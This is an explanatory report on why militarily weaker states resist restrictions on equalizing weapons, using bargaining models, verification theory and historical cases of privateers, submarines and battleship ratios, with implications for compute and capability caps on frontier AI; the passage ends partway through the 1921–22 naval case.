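# Why weaker states resist restrictions on force-multiplying technologies, and what follows for AI agreements

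## What is a force-multiplying technology, and who counts as the weaker state?

Military technologies differ in which states they help most, and landmines and stealth bombers are near opposite ends of the range. An army that expects a larger one to cross its border can lay a minefield, which slows the attackers and keeps them under fire for longer. Mines are also cheap. Oidsalu's *Anti-personnel landmines in Estonia* puts the price of a simple one at around 100 euros and the usual density at from one or two per 100 square meters to one per square meter. At those figures, the mines for a hectare cost between about 10,000 and a million euros.

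The B-21 Raider, a stealth bomber that the United States is testing, has an average procurement cost of $692 million in 2022 dollars, according to the U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider* fact sheet. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100. The Pentagon requested $6.1 billion for the program in fiscal year 2027, after $10.1 billion in 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *FY2027 Weapons* (2026). *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* (Cook, 2026) reports that the first aircraft should reach their base in South Dakota in 2027. For the price of one B-21, a state could buy around six million simple mines. The two weapons do different jobs, but the difference in price suggests which states can afford each.

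The difference matters when governments negotiate limits on weapons, because a rule worded identically for every state can weaken one rival much more than the other. The rival that loses more has a reason to stay out of the agreement. Whether weaker states actually stay out more often is an empirical question, and it now applies to advanced AI as well.

### Equalizing and gap-widening technologies

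A force multiplier is a technology that lets the same troops or money achieve more in war. If 1,000 soldiers with some device can do what 5,000 could do without it, the multiplier is five. The US military's official definition, in its dictionary *JP 1-02* (2010), is a little stricter, requiring that the capability significantly raise the combat potential of a force that both has and employs it. Iraq's minefields in 2003 show why employment matters. They caused very few losses, and Oidsalu notes that Iraqi troops often did not cover them with infantry or artillery fire.

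A multiplier can help both sides of a rivalry and still change the balance between them. The political scientist Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, treats technology as something that multiplies or divides a state's power, separate from the power itself. On that view the arithmetic is simple. Suppose one state has ten times the power of another, and a new technology multiplies the stronger side's power by *s* and the weaker side's by *w*. The ratio between them becomes

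10 × *s* / *w*.

With *s* = 1.5 and *w* = 3, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 5:1. Both states gain power, but the gap halves. A force multiplier that helps the weaker side of a rivalry more than the stronger side is an equalizing technology. If the two numbers were swapped, the ratio would rise to 20:1 and the technology would be gap-widening. If only the stronger state can afford a bomber, the bomber's *w* is exactly 1. Nobody can measure real multipliers this precisely, and a defender may only need to make an invasion not worth the losses, which takes much less power than matching the invader. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that the same weapon can be equalizing in one rivalry and gap-widening in another.

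Landmines can help a weaker side fight a stronger one, but stronger states use them too. In Iraq and Afghanistan, fighters who could not face Western armies in the open buried improvised bombs where those armies moved. According to US Defense Department figures cited by Oidsalu, these devices caused about 60 percent of deaths between 2003 and 2006. On the Korean Peninsula, the United States has defended its need for mines as a way to protect South Korea and deter the North, so there they serve the richer and better-armed alliance. Russia, the larger power in its war with Ukraine, was one of at least four governments whose forces used anti-personnel mines in 2023.

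Which side a technology favors also depends on the period. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists the crossbow and early firearms among the weapons that people in power tried to control because they threatened the existing order. By the early nineteenth century, the advantage had probably moved to strong states. Arreguin-Toft suggests that artillery, firearms and oceangoing navies may have been enormous multipliers for these states, which won 88 percent of their wars against much weaker opponents between 1800 and 1849. Strong states won 49 percent of such wars between 1950 and 1999. The spread of modern arms to weaker opponents is one possible explanation for the fall, but Arreguin-Toft gives more weight to how the two sides' strategies interact, so the trend should not be attributed to technology alone.

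Price can also affect whether a weapon is a force multiplier for a weaker state. Self-destructing mines are safer for civilians, but they cost more than simple ones and stop working within hours or days. An army that wanted to keep a border mined for a whole winter would have to keep buying replacements. If a rule permitted only self-destructing mines, a rich army would still have a usable weapon, but a poor one might not be able to afford it.

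Some soldiers deny that anti-personnel mines are force multipliers. The British general Sir Hugh Beach told the House of Commons in 1995 that their effects were "marginal, not multiplicatory", and knew of no case in which they had decided even a skirmish. In the Korean War they accounted for only one or two percent of losses. Mines are meant to delay an enemy, so casualty counts are a poor measure of their value, but Beach thought the added delay was marginal too. Martin Herem, a former commander of the Estonian defense forces, considers anti-tank mines better at slowing an enemy down. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a study because negotiations kept breaking down over the assumption that anti-personnel mines had high military value, an assumption for which it could find no historical analysis. Governments negotiate based on what they believe a weapon will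 do for them, so a mistaken belief that it is an equalizer can lead them to refuse restrictions just as a correct one can.

### Weaker than whom?

In this report, a weaker state is one with less military power than the rival it fears, whatever its rank in the world. Arreguin-Toft makes the same point with Italy in 1935, which was weaker than the Soviet Union but stronger than Ethiopia. India today is similarly weaker than one neighbor, China, and stronger than another, Pakistan.

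Finland is the case to keep in mind, because nobody would call it a weak country in ordinary speech. It is rich and well armed, and it shares a long border with Russia, which has about 25 times its population. Arreguin-Toft measures power by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces, then halves the stronger side's score to allow for its commitments elsewhere. Even if the Finnish and Russian armies were the same size, that method would put Russia ahead by about twelve to one, well past the five to one at which Arreguin-Toft counts a conflict as asymmetric. (The measure is crude, as its author admits, and leaves out nuclear weapons, which would make the gap larger still.)

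Whether a state counts as the weaker one depends partly on its allies. Finland is much weaker than Russia on its own but not when combined with the rest of NATO, so its status depends partly on how much its government trusts the alliance to defend it. A state can also be strong in one respect and behind in another. In AI, the leading state is the one with the most capable systems and any state behind it is a lagging state, which includes Russia even though it is far stronger than Finland in arms.

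### Who bears each kind of restriction

A restriction is any agreed or imposed limit on a technology. Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control by the stage at which it applies, from access to the underlying technology to its use in war. The four kinds of restriction that matter most here burden different states.

- A ban on use lets states make and store a weapon but forbids them to fire it. The cost falls in wartime, on whichever side would have gained more from firing. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reprisal, and not international disapproval, is what restrains armies in the heat of war. If they are right, such a ban gives little protection to a state that cannot answer in kind.
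- A ban on possession forbids production and stockpiling, as the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions do. It costs most to a state that has built its war plans around the weapon and cannot afford a substitute.
- A numerical cap permits the weapon up to a limit, so everything depends on the numbers. The United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own between the world wars. A cap set at the same level for everyone weighs on whichever state would otherwise have built more.
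- An export control stops suppliers from selling. The supplier loses some sales and keeps the technology, while a buyer that cannot make the item at home goes without. Suppliers can impose such a control without asking the buyer.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018), the source of the naval ratio, describes two ways a state can use negotiations to gain an advantage. It can seek stricter limits on its rival than on itself, as in the Japanese case, or propose equal limits on a type of weapon that suits the rival better. The second method is harder to spot because the text of the agreement looks fair. In Maurer's account, these efforts aren't always cynical, since a government that believes its rival is the more likely aggressor can sincerely think that keeping its own advantage makes war less likely.

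Where states negotiate also affects what a refusal can achieve. Willing states can conclude a treaty among themselves and invite others to join later, and a state that dislikes the treaty can stay out but cannot stop them. The 1997 Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines is a treaty of this kind, and it has 164 members by Oidsalu's count, not including the United States. In a forum that works by consensus, such as the meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, one objection can block a text. A small state therefore has a veto there that it has almost nowhere else in military affairs, and a great power has the same veto. The evidence of refusal is a missing signature in the case of an open treaty, but in a consensus forum it may be a draft that was never adopted or a text diluted until everybody could sign it.

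Some limits require far fewer states to agree. Scharre and Lamberth find agreement more feasible when only a few states have to cooperate, and cite the treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded during the Cold War despite their hostility.

### Limits on AI

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so which models count changes as developers build better ones.

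Most proposals to limit frontier AI would cap either computing power or capability. A cap on computing power limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model, or how much a state may hold in total. It resembles the old limits on warships because chips and data centers are physical objects that inspectors could in principle count. But training methods improve, so the same compute yields a more capable model each year and a fixed cap gradually becomes less restrictive. A cap on capability forbids models above an agreed level of ability, however little compute went into them, which makes it closer to a ban on possession. It directly targets what governments worry about, but the parties have to agree on tests of ability and then trust the results. A state that controls the supply of advanced chips can also restrict their export on its own.

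Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military applications of AI was probably infeasible, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses. They thought limits on specific military uses were more promising. Caps on compute or capability apply to a model before anyone has decided how to use it, so a state that accepts one gives up civilian benefits along with military ones. This makes each side's losses harder to estimate than they were for mines or battleships.

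### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that, within a given rivalry, the weaker state will resist a restriction on an equalizing technology more than the stronger state will. The simpler version, that weaker states resist restrictions on force multipliers, is probably too broad because it ignores which side the technology helps.

Research on arms control in general gives this some support. Sean Watts studied past attempts at arms control and found, as Scharre and Lamberth report, that powerful nations have tried to restrict disruptive weapons for fear of losing their position, and have rarely succeeded. But Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who studied weapons bans in particular, both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor in whether control works. If effectiveness is the whole explanation, governments resist giving up effective weapons whether they are weak or strong.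 Examples of weak states refusing bans therefore can't show that weakness matters unless we compare them with what stronger rivals did about the same weapon.

Strong states that refuse bans on equalizing weapons therefore count against the hypothesis, and the American position on landmines may be an example. Weak states that seek bans also count against it. A weak state that wants to ban a gap-widening weapon contradicts only the broad version, while one that gives up an equalizing weapon contradicts both versions. Calling a technology equalizing whenever weak states defend it would make the hypothesis circular, so the label needs other evidence, such as the weapon's price, its record in war and what military planners believed about it beforehand.

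Finland is an awkward case by that standard. According to BASIC, a security think tank, Finland joined the landmine treaty even though Russia had refused to take part and there was an overwhelming belief that Finland's defense doctrine depended on mines.

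## Why would a weaker state refuse a ban that binds both sides?

A simple example shows how much more an equal ban can hurt one rival than the other, and what would make up for the loss. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, such as a border province, and divide it without fighting, each getting a share equal to its chance of winning a war over it. A state with a 20 percent chance of winning gets 20, and its rival gets 80.

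The assumption about shares is a common starting point in bargaining theory. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay that draws on the political scientist James Fearon, uses the same odds and has the two sides split the stakes roughly in proportion to their strength, because a state would rather fight than accept much less than it could expect to win. Since war would hurt both sides, a range of divisions would keep the peace, and the example uses the one that matches the odds exactly.

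### The arithmetic of a ban

Both states can now acquire a weapon that costs each of them 5 and, if both have it, raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 20 to 35 percent. Without a ban, the weaker state gets 35 minus 5, or 30, and the stronger state gets 65 minus 5, or 60. With a ban, they get 20 and 80. The ban therefore leaves the weaker state 10 worse off and the stronger state 20 better off.

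The weaker state has a reason to refuse even if it is certain that its rival will comply. But the ban also saves the 10 that the two states would have spent on weapons, so any payment between 10 and 20 from the stronger state to the weaker one leaves both better off than they would be without the ban. A payment of 15 leaves the weaker state with 35 and the stronger with 65, the same division that the weapon would have produced, without either state buying it.

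More generally, if the weapon moves the odds by *d* points toward the weaker state and costs each side *c*, a ban leaves the weaker state worse off by *d* − *c* and the stronger state better off by *d* + *c*. The range of payments both would accept is 2*c* wide, which equals the money the two sides save. That range is narrow for cheap weapons such as landmines. If *d* is 15 and *c* is only 0.5, the weaker state would need at least 14.5 and the stronger state would pay at most 15.5. A deal would still be possible, but a small error in either side's estimates could prevent it.

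Some weapons also harm the states that have them, for instance by killing their own civilians after a war. Let that harm be *h* for each side. Without a ban, the weaker state gets 30 − *h*, so it accepts the ban without compensation once *h* exceeds 10. Below that level, the harm still reduces the compensation it needs. At *h* = 6, the weaker state needs only 4, while the stronger state would pay up to 26.

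Finally, suppose the weapon is gap-widening and cuts the weaker state's chance of winning from 20 to 10 percent when both sides have it. The weaker state might still buy the weapon, because facing a stronger state that has it could be worse without one of its own. Without a ban, the weaker state gets 5 and the stronger state gets 85. The stronger state now objects to the ban, and the weaker state would have to give it between 5 and 15 to accept.

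| Weapon | Without a ban (weaker / stronger) | With a ban (weaker / stronger) | Effect of the ban on the weaker state | Effect of the ban on the stronger state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizing | 30 / 60 | 20 / 80 | −10 | +20 |
| Equalizing, with harm of 12 to each side | 18 / 48 | 20 / 80 | +2 | +32 |
| Gap-widening | 5 / 85 | 20 / 80 | +15 | −5 |

These invented numbers show that the harm a weapon does to its owners can outweigh the advantage it gives the weaker side, but they aren't evidence that governments behave this way.

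### Why the payment often fails

States often fail to agree on a payment that would leave both better off, partly because they haggle over its size. Within the range from 10 to 20, every point that one state gains is a point that the other loses. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) treats cooperation between states as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem, and shows that the conditions making an agreement easier to enforce can also make it harder to reach. States that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose by cheating, but also more to gain by holding out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for longer. Each side also has reasons to mislead the other. The weaker state can exaggerate what the weapon is worth to it, and the stronger state can play down how much it wants the ban.

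Even asking for talks can weaken a government's position. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that supporters of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow must all worry about looking too eager, because the other side may then demand concessions in an unrelated dispute. American officials would not want to secure an arms agreement by conceding something that helped Russia win in Ukraine. A 15-point transfer in a model may in practice be a political concession that the stronger state rules out.

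Suppose, though, that the two states settle on 15, and that the prize yields 100 every year. The stronger state promises to pay 15 a year for as long as the ban lasts. In the first year the weaker state has 35, which is 5 more than it would have had with the weapon. Then the stronger state stops paying. The weaker state has destroyed its weapons, so its chance of winning a war is back to 20 percent and it can insist on only 20. A government that foresees gaining 5 once and then losing 10 every year will refuse the ban at the start.

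The weaker state faces a commitment problem. Both states would gain from a promise, but the stronger one will later have a reason to break it, and the weaker one will be unable to stop it because the agreement takes away its means of enforcement. This can happen even if both sign in good faith, since the government that has to honor the promise in ten years may not be the one that made it.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, worked out when this kind of problem leads to war. In the model, two states divide territory over many rounds. In each round one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. The more land a state holds in one round, the better its chance of winning a war in the next. Fearon found that the state losing land keeps giving way, even though this makes it weaker, provided that the odds change smoothly with the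 amount of land. This happens because the proposer takes too little land in each round to make a war worthwhile.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Each slice is then *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *c* is the cost of war to the state conceding land and *δ* is the weight both states put on the next round relative to the present one. If war costs as much as one round's income from all the land (*c* = 1) and *δ* is 0.9, each slice is 1 percent of the land. A state that starts with 20 percent loses everything in about twenty rounds. If land had no effect on military power, the proposer would take 10 percent at once and then stop.

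The result changes when a small concession causes a jump in the rival's odds of winning a war. Fearon's examples are land on the far side of a river or mountain range, and strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. A state may then prefer war to any concession, because its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit the new position. This happens only if one state is dissatisfied enough with the existing division to fight over it, which in Fearon's model requires a moderate imbalance of power.

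A treaty that requires a state to destroy a class of weapons by a fixed date seems closer to the river crossing than to the thin slice. In the example, the weaker state's chance falls from 35 to 20 percent in one step. The comparison is imperfect because Fearon was explaining wars, and a state can stay out of a treaty without fighting anyone. But refusing a treaty is much less damaging to a state than going to war, so a smaller doubt about the rival's promise should be enough to make it refuse.

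The weaker state's decision also depends on how easily it could rearm. If it could rebuild the weapon within a few months, its threat to return to the original outcome of 30 would give the stronger state a reason to keep paying at least 10. If rebuilding took ten years, the threat would be nearly worthless. A state might therefore accept a freeze on production but refuse to destroy its stocks, even if the payment for each were the same.

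Chadefaux (2011) objects, in *Bargaining over power*, that states do not have to rely on promises about money or land, because they can bargain over the sources of power themselves. In the paper's model, an offer divides military resources as well as territory, and this addition is enough to prevent war, however large the coming shift in power. In the worked example, the stronger state could scrap enough bombers to bring the weaker state's chance back up to 35 percent. The two would then divide the prize 35 to 65 without any payment, and each would be 5 better off than if both had bought the weapon. The weaker state would still need to know that the bombers were gone and that its rival was not building new ones.

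Chadefaux gives real examples of such bargains, including the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba and the withdrawal of Indian and Pakistani troops from their common border in 2002. A less encouraging example is from July 30, 1914, when the French prime minister ordered troops to pull back ten kilometers along the whole German border. The two countries were at war within days.

Chadefaux acknowledges that these bargains can require a state to give up too much. The state may have other rivals. If India gave up weapons to reassure Pakistan, it would also be weaker against China. Domestic politics can also be an obstacle. And many sources of military power are valuable for other reasons, so a state that gives up a steelworks loses income as well as the ability to make tanks. Chadefaux also shows that bargaining over power can fail when one state cares more about the future than the other. Fearon's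 model excluded this possibility by assuming that both states were equally patient.

### What inspectors see

Each side needs some way of knowing that the other has given up the weapon. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the failure of arms control, is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors in. They argue that states often don't because inspectors would also see things an enemy could exploit, such as where the air defenses are and how little ammunition is in the depots. This conflict between proving compliance and hiding weaknesses is called the transparency–security trade-off.

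Their model has two players. State B might arm, and state A wants to prevent this and has to monitor B. Each round goes as follows.

1. A either takes some costly action against B or offers it a settlement of their dispute. The action could be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring or stay closed, and accepts or rejects the offer.
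3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment has a fixed cost and only some chance of success.
4. Before the next round, A may learn that B has invested. It is more likely to find out if B is open.

If B is closed, A has to rely on what it can find out alone through spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A also gets inspections, overflights or reports from B if B is open. But this openness may improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen B's.

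Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that B stays closed only to protect its position in a possible conflict. It is not hiding its weapons program, because in the model A already knows that B will arm. Secrecy is therefore poor evidence of cheating. Before 2003, American officials wrongly took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons.

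In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return, which corresponds to the payment in the worked example. B can go back to arming if A becomes less generous, so A has a reason to keep its side. The harder problem is to keep B from cheating. If we leave out the discounting of future rounds, B complies when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

*λ* is the chance that a secret investment succeeds, *τ* is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded, *S* is the total value the deal saves for the two sides, *G* is what B gains from a successful investment compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of investing. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, since A withdraws the reward if the weapon appears or if it detects the program first. The right side is what B expects to gain.

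If *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, B's expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. If A has a 40 percent chance of detecting the program, B expects to lose only 5.2, so it cheats. The deal works once the chance of detection reaches 62.5 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If A's spies and satellites can meet it, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Between the world wars, the naval powers made such a deal on battleships, which were too big to build in secret.

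If A can't meet the minimum alone, B has to open up, but what A learns must not be so useful that A would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep to the deal. This security requirement sets a maximum level of openness. Suppose anything above 50 percent detection would expose so many of B's air defense sites that A would be tempted to strike. The deal needs at least 62.5 percent to stop B from cheating and at most 50 percent to stop A from attacking, so no level of inspection would work. If better-designed inspections raised the maximum to 70 percent, any level between 62.5 and 70 percent would work. No deal is possible when A's own intelligence falls short of the minimum and the minimum is above the maximum.

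Without the trade-off, some deal would always be possible, however tempted B was to cheat, because B could open up until detection was nearly certain without harming itself. On this view, the basic difficulty is again commitment. A can't bind itself to ignore what its inspectors saw, much as the stronger state in the worked example can't bind itself to keep paying.

How severe the trade-off is depends on the weapon and on what is kept near it. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the first ban at a few large plants. To check the second, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is quick, small in scale and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing.

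The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can ease the trade-off. These missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not keep count of them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realized that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have learned about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed access to only one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to avoid embarrassment. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides considered the remaining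 risk acceptable.

### Does exposure hurt the weaker side more?

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this trade-off even though they were close to equal in nuclear arms, so it is not peculiar to weak states. Coe and Vaynman do not label A or B as the weaker side, and their main results also hold when both can arm. But there is reason to expect the weaker side of a rivalry to suffer more from exposure. If inspectors learn where ten missile launchers are, a state with twenty launchers could lose half its force in a surprise attack, while a state with a thousand would have only 1 percent of its force exposed. Weisiger similarly expects monitoring to be harder to reconcile with security when forces are small, as they are in South Asia. The stronger state is also more likely to have the aircraft and missiles to act on what it learns, whereas a weak state may be unable to reach its rival's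 bases even if it knows where they are.

A state can also oppose inspections because they would reveal its weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed them because stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which it thought was tolerable only while other countries did not know. One participant in a 1933 cabinet committee meeting feared that inspections would expose "the nakedness of the land" and make Britain's promise to defend France look worthless. Britain was a great power and so an imperfect example of a weaker state, but the same reasoning applies to any state whose enemies overestimate how well armed it is.

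Political openness may matter as much as military strength. Inspectors learn less that is new in a state where newspapers report on the armed forces and private firms own the relevant factories. In a closed state, they may discover corruption, dissent among officers or the routines of the leader's bodyguards. This suggests Finland would lose less from a given inspection than an equally outmatched dictatorship would. But openness also lets a rival see a good deal before any inspection takes place. American officials thought their openness put them at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, and this was one reason they wanted inspections and the Soviets resisted them.

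It is unclear how much of the failure of arms control this trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman find it in three settings: Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the rivalries, not how much arming the trade-off caused. There is strong archival evidence that officials worried about exposure, but it is harder to show that they would have reached agreement without that worry.

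### Other reasons to refuse

Earlier writers on verification often considered domestic politics the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block treaties mostly because any inspections strict enough to satisfy them would reveal too much. This is plausible for disputes about cheating but doesn't cover disputes about how much to concede. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an American arms agreement that a significant faction in Congress wouldn't oppose for conceding too much. Better inspections would not resolve that objection.

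Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, that domestic upheaval in a rival state can also make agreement more likely. A government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure, and may then risk a deal with intrusive monitoring. In 1987 American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Soviet advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. Upheaval helps explain when states reach agreements, but it doesn't predict which side of an unequal rivalry will object to one. Vaynman's count also includes agreements that winners imposed on defeated enemies, so a weaker state's signature is not always evidence that the terms suited it.

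Arms industries give governments another reason to resist. If weapons factories employ voters, a government may count part of the weapon's cost as a benefit. Suppose each government in the example counts half of the 5 it spends this way. The effective cost falls to 2.5, the weaker state now loses 12.5 from the ban, and the stronger state gains only 17.5. The room for a payment shrinks from 10 to 5. But if this explanation is right, resistance should come from states that make the weapon, and those are often the stronger ones. A weak state that imports all its arms should have little industrial reason to object.

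Prestige is a more serious rival explanation because it can make a deal impossible. If each government values simply having the weapon at *v*, the weaker state needs 10 + *v* to give it up, and the stronger state will pay no more than 20 − *v*. Once *v* exceeds 5, no payment is acceptable to both, even with perfect trust and harmless inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments which believe in nuclear superiority should still want to achieve it as cheaply as possible. That is a fair answer for governments that want the weapon for the advantage it brings, but it doesn't address those that want it as a mark of rank.

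A broader objection is that some rivals do not want the stability that arms control is supposed to provide. NIPP (2025), a paper from an American national security think tank, argues that China and Russia oppose the existing order and that this makes meaningful arms control with them impossible. Opposed goals alone do not prove this. In the worked example, every point of the prize that one state gets is lost to the other, yet a ban with a payment still leaves both better off. NIPP's conclusion would follow if a government valued the arms competition for its own sake, or expected to win it at a cost its rival could not bear.

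Humanitarian norms work in the other direction. Expected condemnation for keeping a weapon is a disadvantage much like *h* in the example, and if it is severe enough, even a weaker state will give up an equalizing weapon without compensation. This could explain why weak states sometimes join bans that leave them more exposed. But in the example the stronger state gains from banning an equalizing weapon whatever the value of *h*, so these norms can't explain why a strong state would refuse. A strong state that refuses, as the United States has with landmines, more likely finds the weapon useful in another rivalry, such as the one in Korea, or doesn't believe it is an equalizer.

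## What happened when earlier agreements touched the weaker side's weapons?

In 1856 the United States refused to give up privateers, privately owned ships that a government licensed to capture enemy merchant ships for profit. It had a large merchant fleet and a small navy, and it believed small navies needed privateers. At a conference in 1921, France refused to give up submarines for similar reasons, but Japan accepted fewer battleships than its rivals.

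### Privateers

The Crimean War ended with a congress in Paris, where seven powers, including Britain, France and Russia, signed a declaration on war at sea. The text, which the ICRC publishes, has four points. It abolished privateering, protected enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships (except contraband such as arms), and made a blockade binding only if the blockading navy had enough ships to enforce it. A government that wanted to join had to accept all four.

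The American Secretary of State, William Marcy, explained the refusal in a note that Piggott (1919) prints in *The Declaration of Paris 1856*. Marcy compared two states with equal merchant fleets and very unequal navies. If the weaker state had no privateers, the stronger one could hold its warships in check with half its own navy or less and send the rest to destroy the weaker state's trade. Privateers could attack the stronger state's merchant ships in every sea, so it would have to spread out its warships to protect them. Banning privateers would therefore force the United States to choose between losing its trade in a war and paying for a large permanent navy, which Marcy considered a financial burden and a danger to civil liberty.

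Marcy asked for a limit on the stronger side's weapon in return. The United States would give up privateers if warships also had to leave private property at sea alone, except for contraband. President Franklin Pierce made the same case to Congress that December. In the Miller Center's text of the *Fourth Annual Message*, Pierce calls the ban "mutual in terms" but says the right it would take away is of little value to one class of states and essential to a far larger class. Pierce reported that Russia's emperor approved of the American amendment and that the French emperor seemed favorable. Britain had not decided when the next American administration suspended the talks in April 1857.

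The declaration protected neutral trade, as Americans had long demanded. But a British parliamentary committee complained in 1860, in a report that Piggott also prints, that the United States had obtained this protection without giving anything in return. A state has little reason to sign an agreement if it can enjoy the concession without signing. The committee expected Americans to stay neutral in European wars and take over much of Britain's shipping business. It also wanted to exempt private property from capture, much as Marcy had proposed, because Britain had more of it at sea than any other country.

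Marcy claimed to speak for every state that was unlikely to dominate the seas, but most of those states disagreed. Nearly all maritime nations soon joined the declaration, according to *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, a history of the diplomacy. Spain and Mexico held out over privateering until 1908 and 1909. Naval weakness alone therefore does not predict refusal. Small trading states probably joined because they usually expected to be neutral, so the protection of neutral goods mattered more to them than the right to license raiders. The historian Lemnitzer argues in *'That Moral League of Nations Against the United States'* that Britain and France meant to isolate the Americans with a universal rule and then force them to accept it.

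The American position changed in 1861, when the rival became the southern states that had left the Union. They had almost no navy, and their president announced that he would license privateers. The government in Washington now had the stronger fleet. Secretary of State William Seward offered to join the declaration, as *Seward and the Declaration of Paris* (Adams, 1912) recounts. Dayton, the American minister in Paris, reported in *Mr. Dayton to Mr. Seward* that he had authority to accept the four points, though he still asked for Marcy's amendment. Britain and France would agree only if American membership had no bearing on the civil war, as Dayton wrote in a later dispatch, and the talks failed.

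This reversal is better evidence for the hypothesis than the refusal of 1856, because it shows one country changing its position on the same weapon when it faced a weaker rival instead of a stronger one. A different party had come to power in the meantime, but the country also had an obvious military reason to switch. The United States never joined the ban, but by 1898 it had a modern navy and chose not to use privateers in its war with Spain. The ban has lasted more than 160 years among its members.

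### Submarines

In the First World War, German submarines sank more than eleven million tons of merchant shipping. Britain depended on imported food and had the most to fear from another such campaign. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, where the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy negotiated limits on their navies, the British proposed abolishing submarines. They offered to scrap their own, which they described as the largest submarine fleet in the world, but none of the other four powers agreed.

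France had just accepted a limit of 175,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), a third of the British limit. *France Accepts Ratio*, a press report from the time, predicted that the French would compensate by seeking the largest possible allowance of submarines. The French prime minister, Aristide Briand, said that capital ships were for attack, while light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines were for defense. France would accept cuts only in capital ships.

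Albert Sarraut, who led the French delegation after Briand went home, said that France needed submarines to protect its troop transports and lines of communication. According to *France's Fears*, another press report, he also objected to larger powers denying submarines to smaller nations by force or moral pressure. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes suggested a compromise of 60,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, with the others keeping roughly what they had. France demanded 90,000 tons.

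The British delegate Arthur Balfour replied that a submarine fleet so out of proportion to France's battle fleet must be meant for sinking merchant ships. He said Britain would reserve the right to build whatever smaller vessels it needed in response. The Spectator (1922) reported this exchange and the Italian delegate's grave concern about the French decision. Italy had opposed abolishing submarines. It wanted them for its own defense but did not want its neighbor to have 90,000 tons of them.

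The conference set no limit on the number or total tonnage of submarines. The five powers instead signed a treaty on how to use them, under which a submarine had to stop and search a merchant ship before attacking it and could not sink it until the crew was safe. France never ratified the treaty, so it never took effect. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed that each could have up to 52,700 tons of submarines, but France and Italy did not join them. The rules on use reappeared in agreements of 1930 and 1936, and Germany and the United States disregarded them in the Second World War.

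If Britain was the rival that mattered to France, the case fits the hypothesis well. Abolition would have taken away France's cheapest means of threatening a much larger navy, and Britain offered no compensation beyond giving up its own submarines, which it needed less. But Sarraut said that France feared powers absent from the conference, and Britain was present. The American refusal also fits the hypothesis poorly, because the United States had just won equality with Britain in capital ships. Its naval advisers wanted submarines partly to defend distant possessions such as the Philippines, where Japan would have had the advantage early in a war. By 1930 the American government supported abolition, while France and Japan still opposed it.

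### Battleships and Pacific bases

Japan accepted a lower limit on capital ships even though it was the weaker party. On December 15, 1921, the conference agreed on a ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan (The Spectator, 1921), which meant 525,000 tons each for the first two and 315,000 for Japan. Japan kept its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted it to scrap, and in return Britain and the United States got extra modern ships.

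Japanese naval planners had wanted seven tons for every ten American tons. They believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would need to be about 50 percent stronger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger at 10:7, just short of what it needed, but 67 percent stronger at 10:6. They therefore thought that the choice between the two ratios could decide whether Japan was able to defend itself.

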